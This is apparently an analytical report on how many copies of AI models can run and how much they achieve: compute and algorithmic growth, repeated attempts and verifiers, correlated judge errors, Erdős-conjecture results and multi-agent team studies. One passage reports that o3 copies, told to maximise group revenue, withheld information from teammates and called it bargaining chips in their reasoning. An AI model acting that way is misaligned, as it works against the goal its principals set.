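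The 90% interval of 4.2x to 5.1x covers uncertainty about which chips companies bought, but not about whether real software reaches the calculated speeds. In a test with the model Kimi K3, a GB300, which is a Blackwell chip, reached only about half its calculated throughput. If older chips fall short by the same proportion, the growth rate doesn't change. If only Blackwell chips fall short, the growth rate could be as low as 2.9x rather than 4.6x.

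Growth will probably slow even if the estimate is right. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity for agents as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6x growth in total capacity. The improvement from the H200 to the GB300 was also unusually large. Li's calculation gives a gain of only about 2.2x per chip for the next step, from the GB300 to Rubin.

Multiplying 4.6x by the threefold algorithmic gain would also double-count hardware gains. The 3x already includes any savings from larger memory and shorter number formats, because Gundlach and colleagues adjusted only for peak computation. Adjusting instead for the B300's measured advantage on agent work left about 2x for algorithms. With that figure, the number of agents the world could run grows about 9x a year (4.6 × 2), close to the 7.8x above.

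### Four ways to use a gain

Running more copies is only one way to use an efficiency gain. Suppose each token falls to a quarter of its former cost, and a company still spends what it used to spend on 1,000 copies of the hypothetical model, each writing 80 tokens a second.

It could run 4,000 copies at the same speed, which suits a large pile of separate tasks.

The budget could pay for faster copies, but by Erdil's formula, output at 380 tokens a second costs about 2.5 times as much per token, even with short texts. The budget would then cover only about 340 copies, which together would write 1.6 times as much as the original 1,000. The extra speed can still be worth the cost when each step of a job depends on the one before.

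The company could also let the model use four times as many reasoning tokens on each task. It would finish as many tasks a day as before, and the answers might be better.

Finally, it could switch to a model with four times as many active parameters and still run 1,000 copies, but somebody has to train that model first. If the training text grows in proportion, training takes 16 times as much computation, which costs about $340 million at the old prices instead of $21 million. Even if training has also become four times cheaper, it costs $84 million.

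### Training more to run the model for less

Developers can often get the same performance with more training and less inference, or the reverse. Distilling a large model into a small one moves computation into training, while long chains of thought move it into inference.

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that developers should use similar amounts of computation for training and inference. Suppose a developer uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference, and that ten times as much training would cut inference to a tenth. The developer would then use 10 units for each, reducing the total from 101 units to 20.

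The best split between training and inference depends on how much inference each increase in training saves. If increasing training by β factors of ten reduces inference by α factors of ten, training should get α ÷ (α + β) of the total. For example, if ten times as much training reduces inference a hundredfold, α is 2 and β is 1, so training should get two-thirds. A developer with 300 units would then use 200 for training and 100 for inference. Another 1% of training would take 2 units and reduce inference by about 2%, which is also 2 units, so small changes in either direction don't help.

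Heavy use makes extra training worthwhile because the developer pays for training once and saves on every token afterwards. A developer with the hypothetical model's $21 million training budget, following the usual Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, would train a model with about 320 billion parameters on 6.3 trillion tokens. At 10% utilisation, a million tokens from this model would cost about $4.40.

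A model half that size could perform equally well if it trained on more text. Suppose both exponents in the scaling law from the section on algorithms are 0.35, and parameters and text contribute equally to the loss. The smaller model then needs about 2.5 times as much text, which makes training 25% more expensive, an increase of about $5 million. Each million tokens costs $2.20 less, so the extra training pays for itself after about 2.4 trillion tokens. That takes three hours at the 19 trillion tokens a day that Epoch estimated for GPT-5, and eight months for a company serving 10 billion tokens a day.

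Shrinking the model further takes much more training compute. At Villalobos and Atkinson's rate of 16 times the training compute for a fifth of the inference compute, a model five times smaller would have to train on about 80 times as much text, or 500 trillion tokens in this example. A developer would probably run out of good text well before then. The hypothetical model, with 200 training tokens per parameter, already uses some extra training compute to reduce inference compute.

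Actual spending matches the equal-split rule only loosely. At 19 trillion tokens a day, the hypothetical model would use as much arithmetic on inference in just over three days as it did in its final training run. The rule fits better if all research computation counts as training, since Epoch assumed that OpenAI uses 44% of its computing power to run models. Epoch also says the split could be unequal because developers may run out of ways to save on inference, they can't predict demand exactly, and limited memory bandwidth may affect inference more than training.

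### Train once, deploy many

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued in a 2025 Epoch AI publication that AI has *increasing returns to scale*, meaning that twice as much computation produces more than twice as much output. A developer can use the extra computation both to run twice as many copies and to train a better model, which improves every copy.

Let T be the computation used for training, I the computation used for inference, and f(T, I) the resulting output. The argument needs two assumptions. The first is that, for a given model, twice as many copies produce twice as much:

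f(T, I) = g(T) × I

Here g(T) is the output per unit of inference, which depends on how well the developer trained the model. The second assumption is that a developer can replace training with inference at a fixed rate. If it cuts training by a factor of x, it can keep output the same by raising inference by a factor of x^c:

f(T, I) = f(T ÷ x, I × x^c)

Setting x equal to T turns the right-hand side into f(1, I × T^c). By the first assumption, this is proportional to I × T^c, so:

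Output ∝ I × T^c

Doubling both T and I therefore multiplies output by 2^(1+c). Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. At c = 1, output would quadruple.

Villalobos and Atkinson's earlier estimates of how training and inference can replace each other give a rough test of this value. *Tree search* explores possible moves before choosing one, and *pruning* removes the least important parameters and retrains the rest.

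| Method | Change in training | Equivalent change in inference | Implied c | Output if all computation doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model for longer | 16x | 5x | 0.6 | 3x |
| Tree search in the board game Hex, strong play | 40x | 13x | 0.7 | 3x |
| Tree search in Hex, weaker play | 10x | 40x | 1.6 | 6x |
| Pruning an image model | 5x | 10x | 1.4 | 5x |
| Repeated attempts, costly checking | 10x | 28x | 1.5 | 5.5x |
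| Repeated attempts, cheap checking | 1,000x | 1,000,000x | 2.0 | 8x |

The high values for repeated attempts probably don't apply to most uses of AI. They measure how much inference a developer needs to make up for less training. If a model already solves a task in one attempt, better training can't save any attempts. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that, overall, cutting inference tenfold takes 10 to 100 times as much training. That puts c between 0.5 and 1, so doubling all computation would multiply output by 2.8 to 4.

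The rate of exchange also holds only over a limited range, often a few factors of ten. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that training and inference can grow together, so the developer doesn't have to keep replacing one with the other. But every product needs some minimum amount of computation. A model can't produce an original token with less than about one operation, for example. Output per operation therefore can't rise forever, so increasing returns can last only for some number of doublings.

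Erdil and Besiroglu then imagine an economy in which AI systems make computer chips and use all their output to make more. With K as the stock of chips and q as the share used for training, growth follows two equations:

dK/dt = (1 − q) × K × T^c

dT/dt = q × K

The first gives the rate at which new chips appear, and the second the rate at which training computation accumulates. More chips allow more training, which raises the output of every chip used for inference. Each time the number of chips doubles, training computation roughly doubles too, and the growth rate rises by a factor of about 2^c, so growth keeps accelerating. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that this model is unrealistic, because in it chips never wear out and only computation limits production.

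### Do extra copies find equally valuable work?

It is reasonable to assume that twice as many copies produce twice as many tokens or finished tasks, but less reasonable to assume that they produce twice as much value. A shop with 500,000 customer messages a month gains nothing from copies that could answer another 500,000. Companies usually give AI the most valuable suitable tasks first, so extra copies tend to do less valuable work, and a large increase in supply also lowers the price of each task. Erdil and Besiroglu set these price effects aside.

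Returns can still increase even if the value per task falls fairly far. With c equal to 1, doubling computation doubles output twice, so total value more than doubles if each doubling of output multiplies it by more than about 1.41, the square root of 2. With c at 0.6, each doubling of output has to multiply total value by more than about 1.54. These thresholds apply if better training only reduces the computation each task needs. Better training can also let a model do work that no number of copies of an older model could do, which would make the returns larger.

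A lack of useful work doesn't seem to be the main limit now. Epoch AI expects a shortage of computation soon if current trends continue, especially for agents working with long texts. This would raise the price of the best models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. But demand at today's scale is weak evidence about what would happen with 90 times as many copies.

### An estimate of 25x a year

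In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the number of AI copies at near-frontier capability could grow about 25x a year. They get this figure by multiplying a 10x yearly gain in inference efficiency by 2.5x yearly growth in inference compute.

The estimate of a tenfold yearly gain is based mainly on prices. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and by early 2025 a better model cost about $0.04. That fall already includes cheaper computation, and the 2.5x also includes better chips, so the combined estimate of 25x a year (10 × 2.5) appears to count chip progress twice. Dividing by 1.49 to remove the double counting reduces it to about 17x. The price fall may also include lower profit margins. Using the threefold algorithmic gain instead of the tenfold one gives 7.5x (3 × 2.5). Over three years, 25x a year becomes almost 16,000x,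 while 7.5x a year becomes about 420x.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also support the tenfold gain with a rule of thumb. They estimate that *effective training compute*, which combines the computation used for training with gains in algorithmic efficiency, grows over 10x a year, and that each doubling roughly halves the inference cost of an existing capability. The second estimate is equivalent to setting c to 1. If c were 0.6, inference efficiency would rise about 4x a year, and the number of copies would grow about 10x a year. Much of this gain depends on training budgets continuing to grow.

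The 25x figure could also be too low a measure of what the copies achieve. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that developers can run more capable models instead of more copies at the same level of capability, and that companies already tend to use models near the frontier.

They estimate that human research effort grows about 4% a year and conclude that AI's contribution is growing over 500 times faster. That figure compares yearly increases of 2,400% and 4%. Measured by doubling time, the gap is about 80-fold, since AI's contribution doubles every 2.6 months and human research effort every 18 years. If AI's contribution grew 7.5x a year instead, it would double about every four months.

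Their main conclusion doesn't depend on growth as fast as 25x a year. They calculate that a century of technological progress in a decade would take about 600 times as much research effort by the end of that decade, or 10,000 times to allow for slow physical experiments. Even the larger increase requires growth of only 2.5x a year. Their calculation allows for research getting harder and for researchers duplicating each other's work, but it assumes that AI can do almost all the thinking involved in research.

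The growth rate matters more for when AI would match human research effort. Suppose AIs capable of research at first contribute a thousandth as much as people do, and their contribution grows in proportion to their number. They would catch up in just over two years if their number grew 25x a year, or in about three and a half years at 7.5x.

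## What independent attempts at the same problem add

The simplest way to use many copies on one problem is to give them all the same prompt and let each work alone. If each copy succeeds with probability p, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

Chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and about 460 give a 99% chance. While the chance of at least one success is still small, it grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts, so running ten times as many copies helps about as much as using a model that succeeds ten times as often per attempt.

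The share of problems solved rises more slowly with repeated attempts when the problems vary in difficulty. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem in half of a set and a 0.1% chance of solving each problem in the other half. It solves about 5% of the set on its first attempt, and putting 5% into the formula predicts that 100 attempts will solve over 99%. But 100 attempts solve nearly all of the easier half and less than a tenth of the harder half, or about 55% of the set. Even 1,000 attempts solve only about 82%. If p is zero for some of the problems, or so small that nobody could afford enough attempts, those problems limit the share of the set that more copies can solve.

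### Ten thousand attempts per problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how many problems the models of the time could solve with repeated attempts. The models made up to 10,000 separate attempts at each of about 130 problems in school maths, competition maths, formal proof and programming. For SWE-bench Lite, a set of bugs from real software, each attempt was a full session with tools, so they stopped at 250. They call the share of problems that at least one attempt solves *coverage*.

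| Model and problems | Coverage, one attempt | Coverage, many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M, competition maths | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
| Gemma-2B, competitive programming | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |

By trying often, a weaker model solved more of the bugs in SWE-bench Lite than the best single-attempt system, which solved 43%. Repeated attempts could also cost less. Five attempts per bug with DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39 and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. But the Pythia models, which probably saw little code in training, solved no competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts.

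Coverage rose slowly and steadily as the number of attempts grew by several factors of ten, which is puzzling because the formula predicts that failures on each problem should fall exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained this using the Pythia models' results on 128 maths problems. Failures on each problem did fall exponentially, but many problems had success rates close to zero, and these accounted for most of the remaining failures once the models had solved the easier ones. If the density of problems with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts eventually falls in proportion to k^−b.

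If b is 0.3, for example, halving the number of unsolved problems takes ten times as many attempts. In the previous section, better chips and algorithms let the same budget pay for about 4.5 times as many copies after a year. Using all the extra copies for more attempts would solve only about a third of the problems still unsolved, leaving 64% of them (4.5^−0.3 = 0.64). Three years of gains, or 90 times as many copies, would solve about three-quarters of them.

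More recent experiments show that the gain depends on the kind of task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They compared spending a fixed number of tokens on one long attempt with splitting those tokens among several shorter ones. Splitting helped most on medical questions and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. It helped least on tasks where the model works in a persistent environment, such as a software project, presumably because the model has to explore the project again in each new attempt.

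A copy that is told whether its last answer was right can also do better than one that isn't. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model submit repeatedly raised its success rate by 25 percentage points when it was told after each submission whether the answer was correct, and by 9 points when it wasn't. Both figures count a question as solved if any submission was right. Copies that work separately can't learn from each other's failures this way, though agents that divide the work can.

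Newer models also solved tasks that older ones never solved. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solvable by a model if at least two separate attempts solved it, and the number of solvable tasks grew with each generation on all six benchmarks they analysed.

### Picking the right answer

Coverage is only useful if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. A *verifier* is a test, proof checker or judge that separates correct answers from wrong ones. One success among 10,000 attempts is enough if a reliable verifier can identify it. Otherwise, people usually take the most common answer, or have another model score the answers and keep the highest-scoring one.

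In experiments by Brown and colleagues, neither voting nor a scoring model came close to matching coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. When Llama-3-8B went from 100 attempts per problem to 10,000 on competition maths, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the share of problems for which either method chose the right answer rose from 40.5% to 41.4% at best.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) explains why the gains from voting level off. With more attempts, the model's most common answer becomes more certain to win the vote, even if it is wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Among 1,000 attempts, at least one will almost certainly be right, but the wrong answer will almost certainly win the vote.

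Voting can also produce the right answer when most of a model's attempts are wrong. If the right answer comes up 30% of the time and no wrong answer more than 10%, the right answer wins the vote. This happened often with Llama-3.2-1B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but voting got 45% of the full set right.

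| Model and problems | One attempt | Voting | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500, 256 attempts | 27% | 45% | 88% |
| Llama-3-8B, school maths, 10,000 attempts | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| Llama-3-70B, school maths, 10,000 attempts | 93% | 97% | 100% |

On MATH-500, voting stopped improving results after about 64 attempts. The first few votes usually help, and in *OMIBench* (2026), a test of olympiad-level problems with several images, scores were still rising with each doubling up to 16 attempts, the most tested. These models are small or old by current standards, but agents built on newer ones also fail to make full use of extra attempts. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on searching, coding, reasoning and using tools. More attempts raised coverage, but the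 agents consistently failed to pick out all the successes.

Most correct answers to school maths problems seem to come from sound reasoning rather than lucky guesses, even though coverage counts only the final answer. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning that ended in a correct answer, and over 90% were sound, including most of those for problems the model rarely solved. A better judge would therefore usually have had sound reasoning on which to base its choice.

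Lucky guesses are a bigger concern in multiple-choice tests. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, while a vote among them was right on 84.3% and the best single model on 90.5%. But 15 independent random guesses among four options would include the right answer 98.7% of the time. Comparing the vote with the best single model is more informative, and the vote scored 6.2 percentage points lower.

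A verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers can undo the benefit of many attempts. Suppose a model solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts, and the verifier accepts every correct answer but also 1% of wrong ones. After 100 wrong answers, there is a 63% chance that the verifier has accepted at least one. About ten out of eleven accepted answers are wrong, and more attempts don't improve that proportion.

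Software tests are imperfect verifiers. In SWE-bench Lite, Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of problems had tests that could give different results for the same code. For 35 of 122 problems, the competitive programming tests rejected some solutions that the dataset listed as correct. Rejecting good answers wastes attempts, but accepting bad ones is usually worse, because the user gets a wrong answer that appears verified.

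### Why nine judges can count as two

Copies of one model fail alike because the same problems are hard for all of them and they tend to give the same wrong answers. A model picks its words partly at random, but its repeated attempts are like tosses of one biased coin. Bay and Yearick compared five separate batches of attempts at the same problems and found that each problem's success rate hardly changed between batches. Running another batch gives a more precise estimate of the model's bias but doesn't correct it.

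This matters when people average the judgements of several models, for example to grade essays or decide whether an answer is acceptable. Let ρ be the average correlation between two judges' errors, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always make the same ones. The average of k judgements is then only as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

Effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

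If ρ is 0.1, 100 judges count as about 9, and no number of judges can count as more than 10 (1 ÷ ρ).

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. On two other datasets, the panel scored 6.5 and 2.5 points below its best member.

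All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some of these may not be ordinary errors, because people disagreed a lot on a third of the items. Kohli estimates that shared difficulty explains only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

Using different models makes errors somewhat less correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, combined 21 judges made from different models and prompts. The correlation between errors was 0.53 for judges from the same model family and 0.34 for judges from different families. By the formula, any number of judges from one family count as at most 1.9 independent judges, and any number from different families count as at most 2.9. The 21 judges together counted as about 2.6 independent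 judges but still beat every individual judge, so a panel can be useful even when its members' errors are strongly correlated.

Models from different developers often agree on wrong answers too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models and found that when both were wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Agreement was slightly higher between models from the same company. It was also higher between more accurate models, so it may increase as models improve. In the Colombian law test, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

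A model's confidence in its answer isn't a reliable way to detect these shared mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) gave 46 science questions to GPT-4.1 and three Claude models, and all four got six of them wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, each usually repeated it in most of its attempts. The sample is too small to say how common this is.

Different models also write more alike than one might hope. Kohli cites a 2025 study by Jiang and colleagues, who found strikingly similar responses across models even to open-ended requests and call this pattern an "artificial hivemind." A company that asks 1,000 copies for product ideas may therefore get far fewer than 1,000 different ideas.

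The effective-number formula doesn't apply to coverage, the chance that at least one attempt is right. Nine judges may be worth only two independent ones when their answers are averaged, but one of them can still be right when the other eight are wrong, and a reliable verifier would find that answer.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Mathematics with a proof checker is close to the ideal case for repeated attempts. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe a test of 68 conjectures that nobody had resolved as of August 2026. Nearly all come from the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the conjectures for their interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs, and a program then checks every step. False successes should be extremely rare, though a model may find a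 correct argument and run out of money before it can write it in Lean.

Five models each got one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time per attempt. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none. At a 3% success rate, a solution costs about $10,000 on average, including the failed attempts.

Epoch AI then ran more attempts with Astra, which raised the total to five conjectures. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of all the attempts at over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run.

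| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| No. 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| No. 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| No. 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| No. 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| No. 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

Total spending was probably about six times the cost of the official run, and it produced two and a half times as many solutions. The spending ratio would be eleven if the official run had cost $20,000, but it probably cost more. Astra's prices weren't public at the time, so Epoch enforced the limit using a cheaper model's prices, and failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. At that cost per attempt, the official run cost about $37,000.

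The extra solutions also can't be credited to repetition, because Epoch raised the budget per attempt and changed the agent's setup at the same time. All the successes on the three additional conjectures cost more than $300. One of them, the disproof of No. 1 for $405, came from the official run, but Epoch excluded it for exceeding the limit. All the successes that cost less than $300 were on Nos. 74 and 126, which Astra solved every time it tried. Repeating a $300 attempt therefore never solved a new problem in these results, and longer attempts may have mattered more than additional ones.

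The failures are weak evidence about how many problems Astra would solve with many more attempts. It tried most of the 56 other conjectures about three times each, and a model that solves a problem a third of the time still fails three times in a row in 30% of cases. Even taken together, the failures leave the number very uncertain. If Astra had a 1% chance of solving each of the 56 on any given attempt, it would fail all 172 attempts about 18% of the time. A hundred attempts at each would then solve about 35 of them, compared with none if its chance were zero.

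Finding out by making a hundred attempts at each of 56 conjectures would cost about $6 million, since the total spending was roughly $1,100 per completed attempt. In the optimistic case, that is around $180,000 per solution, far above the $10,000 average from the official run, which included the easiest problems.

Repeated successes didn't always produce different solutions. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think that the two disproofs of No. 1 are essentially the same, and that the ten solutions to Nos. 74 and 126 contain three distinct arguments for each problem. A second proof doesn't help someone who only wants to know whether a conjecture is true, but it might help a mathematician looking for new ideas.

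The Erdős test has gaps, but its reported results include failures. When OpenAI announced ten mathematical results in August 2026, its researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems without success, but OpenAI didn't disclose how many, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*. The number matters because ten successes in twenty attempts would suggest a much higher p than ten in ten thousand.

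Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. Another method, a better model or a larger budget could therefore solve at least some of the problems that Astra failed to solve in Epoch's attempts. We can't tell which of these made the difference from the number of solutions alone.

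## What copies achieve when they divide the work

Copies can also split a job so that each does a different part. This saves time only on the parts that can run at once. *Amdahl's law*, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the limit. If a share s of the job has to happen in sequence and n copies split the rest evenly:

Speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

Suppose a job takes one copy 100 hours, and 10 of those hours have to happen in sequence because each step depends on the result of the one before. Ten copies can split the other 90 hours and finish them in 9, so the job takes 19 hours. A hundred copies take 10.9 hours and a thousand take 10.09. A thousand copies therefore finish the job only 9.9 times faster than one copy, and going from 100 copies to 1,000 saves about 49 minutes.

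How much copies speed up a job depends far more on the share of the work that must happen in sequence than on the number of copies. If that share is 1%, 1,000 copies finish the job 91 times as fast as one copy. If it is half, no number of copies can more than double the speed.

Amdahl's law limits how much time copies can save by dividing a job, but it doesn't raise the job's cost. Idle copies generate no tokens, and an operator can use their chips for other work in the meantime. A perfectly divided job would cost the same however many copies shared it, but in practice dividing a job creates extra work.

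### The work that dividing adds

Before copies can divide a job, someone has to understand it well enough to split it into parts. Each copy needs enough background to do its part, whereas a copy working alone already has that background in its context. Afterwards, someone has to merge the results and repair any conflicts. If one copy changes a program to store prices in cents while another writes code that expects dollars, each part may work on its own but fail when the two are combined.

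These costs can make a larger team slower than a smaller one. Suppose each copy adds six minutes of coordination to the 100-hour job, and none of this coordination can happen in parallel:

Hours = 10 + 90 ÷ n + 0.1 × n

The fastest team then has 30 copies and takes 16 hours. A hundred copies take almost 21 hours, and a thousand take 110, which is longer than one copy takes alone.

The work of coordination can also grow faster than the team. Fred Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, point out that n agents form n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs that might need to talk to each other. Ten agents form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. If agents communicate only through a coordinator, a hundred of them need just a hundred links, but the coordinator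 has to keep up with all their messages.

Wu and colleagues had teams of 1 to 32 agents develop eight web applications, such as a ticket-booking site, using the model Kimi K2. Token use *per agent* was lowest in teams of about eight, which they call the efficient team size. But total token use kept rising with the number of agents, so eight agents still cost more than one. They didn't compare the quality of the applications or how quickly they were finished across team sizes, so we can't tell whether the extra agents were worth paying for.

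### Teams and single agents on the same budget

A team can look better than a single agent because it uses more computation. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this advantage by giving single agents and small teams the same tools, instructions and token budget. They tested nine models, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six sets of tasks.

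The researchers organised the teams in four ways. In some teams, a coordinator assigned the work and checked the results. In others, the agents debated until they agreed. Hybrid teams had a coordinator, but their agents could also message each other directly. In independent teams, the agents never communicated, and the system joined their outputs without checking them. The table shows average success rates for three of the five arrangements.

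| Tasks | One agent | Team with a coordinator | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 17% |

In financial analysis, one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third looked at business operations. A single agent had to do these one after another, and its research was shallow and too narrow. The coordinator raised the success rate by 81%.

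The Minecraft tasks involve making objects from raw materials, where each move depends on the last. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall. A team had one agent look up the recipe, a second check the available materials and a third craft the wall. The second agent's work was unnecessary because every agent could already see the materials. All four kinds of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on these tasks.

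Communication used up much of the token budget. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, and a team with a coordinator took 27.7. With an average budget of 4,800 tokens, the single agent had about 670 tokens per turn and the team only about 170. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to these results, in which doubling the number of agents roughly triples the number of turns. At ten agents, the curve predicts about 157 turns, leaving about 30 tokens for each.

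A budget of 4,800 tokens is very small. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used at least 100,000 tokens for each hour the work would take a person, so 4,800 tokens would cover less than three minutes of that work. In a job that lasts days, agents can work for hours between messages, so coordination might take up a much smaller share of the budget. The study also compares success rates rather than finishing times, so it doesn't show how much time a team could save.

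Averaged over all tasks and team structures, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. They call this their most robust finding, but the statistical support is weaker than that suggests. In their strictest test, teams still tend to do better where a single agent does well, but this mostly reflects how easy the tasks are. The evidence that extra agents help less in those cases doesn't hold up in that test. The 45% threshold did match 15 of 16 later comparisons, but each used only 20 tasks.

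The study also reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2-fold, but this figure is an estimate of wasted work based on the agents' tokens. The share of failed tasks rose much less, from 53% with one agent to 63% with independent ones.

### A hundred agents with a piece of the data each

Kim and colleagues tested teams of at most nine agents. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, tested teams of up to 100. They divided the data for each problem equally among the agents, which had to communicate to work out the answer. The success rate is the share of agents that submitted the correct answer for the whole problem. The study ran 30 tasks with six team sizes, three ways of communicating and three models, or 1,620 experiments in total.

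In the easiest tasks, such as finding the largest number, each agent can send one result to a colleague who combines them. In the middle group, agents mainly need results from their neighbours, as when calculating a running total. The hardest tasks, such as sorting a list, may require information from every agent. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the three models, had these success rates:

| Agents | Combining results | Working with neighbours | Using everyone's data |
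|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 62% | 36% |
| 10 | 69% | 28% | 10% |
| 50 | 38% | 17% | 0% |
| 100 | 41% | 14% | 0% |

Part of this decline came from larger problems, because the amount of data grew with the number of agents. Liu and colleagues also gave all the data to a single copy of another model, GPT-OSS-120B. On the hardest tasks, this copy succeeded 80% of the time with two agents' worth of data and 10% of the time with a hundred agents' worth. Teams of the same model, with the data divided among them, succeeded 41% and 0% of the time. Dividing the data therefore lowered the success rate at both sizes, but even the single copy usually failed on the largest problems.

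The agents usually chose a sensible way to communicate. When looking for the largest number, they sent their results to one agent without being told to. But they often made mistakes with the information. One agent submitted an answer after hearing from only 28 of 100 agents and was far off. In another run, the agents produced 12 different answers to the same calculation. On the hardest tasks, choosing a leader made results worse because the leader had too much data to process.

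All three models have freely available parameters and are weaker than the best current ones. Liu and colleagues left out closed models because of their cost. An ordinary program could solve any of these tasks in well under a second once it had the data, so the zeros may be weak evidence about how agents that can write and run code would perform. They are better evidence about tasks where every agent has to understand what all the others know.

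### From ten agents to twenty

Copies of a model don't always help each other, even when they lose nothing by helping. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), Yadav, Black and Sourbut gave teams of ten copies tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other copies held. They told the copies to maximise the group's revenue and let them request and send information without penalty. With perfect cooperation, a team could complete 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 161, and copies of OpenAI's o3 completed only 34.

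To find out why, the researchers automated one side of the exchange. o3 reached 95% of the maximum when a program answered every request, but 15% when a program made the requests and o3 had to answer them. The model could do the tasks but often withheld information, and in its written reasoning it described some pieces of information as bargaining chips. Instructions that spelled out when to request, send and submit raised its output by 83%, and a small bonus for sharing almost tripled output.

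Yadav and colleagues then doubled the teams to 20 copies. Total output rose for seven of the eight models but usually didn't double. Output per copy fell by 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 23% for Claude Sonnet 4 and by about half for DeepSeek-R1. It rose slightly for o3 and GPT-4.1-mini, the two worst teams. With only five runs for each model, some of these changes could be due to chance.

The paper reports a much steeper loss of efficiency. In its figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of ready tasks that the copies submitted fell from 99.8% with ten copies to 73.2% with 20. This appears to compare two different measures. For all eight models, the 20-copy figure equals the number of completed tasks divided by 400, the theoretical maximum. Calculated the same way, Gemini's ten-copy figure would be 80.5%, so the real drop was about seven percentage points.

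### Discussions among older models

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that performance often peaked at a few copies and then declined. One to eight copies discussed the same question for three rounds, each reading everything said before, and the first copy gave the final answer. Small models only got worse as more copies joined. The larger Qwen2.5-72B answered 61% of abstract algebra questions correctly with two copies, 73% with four and 65% with eight.

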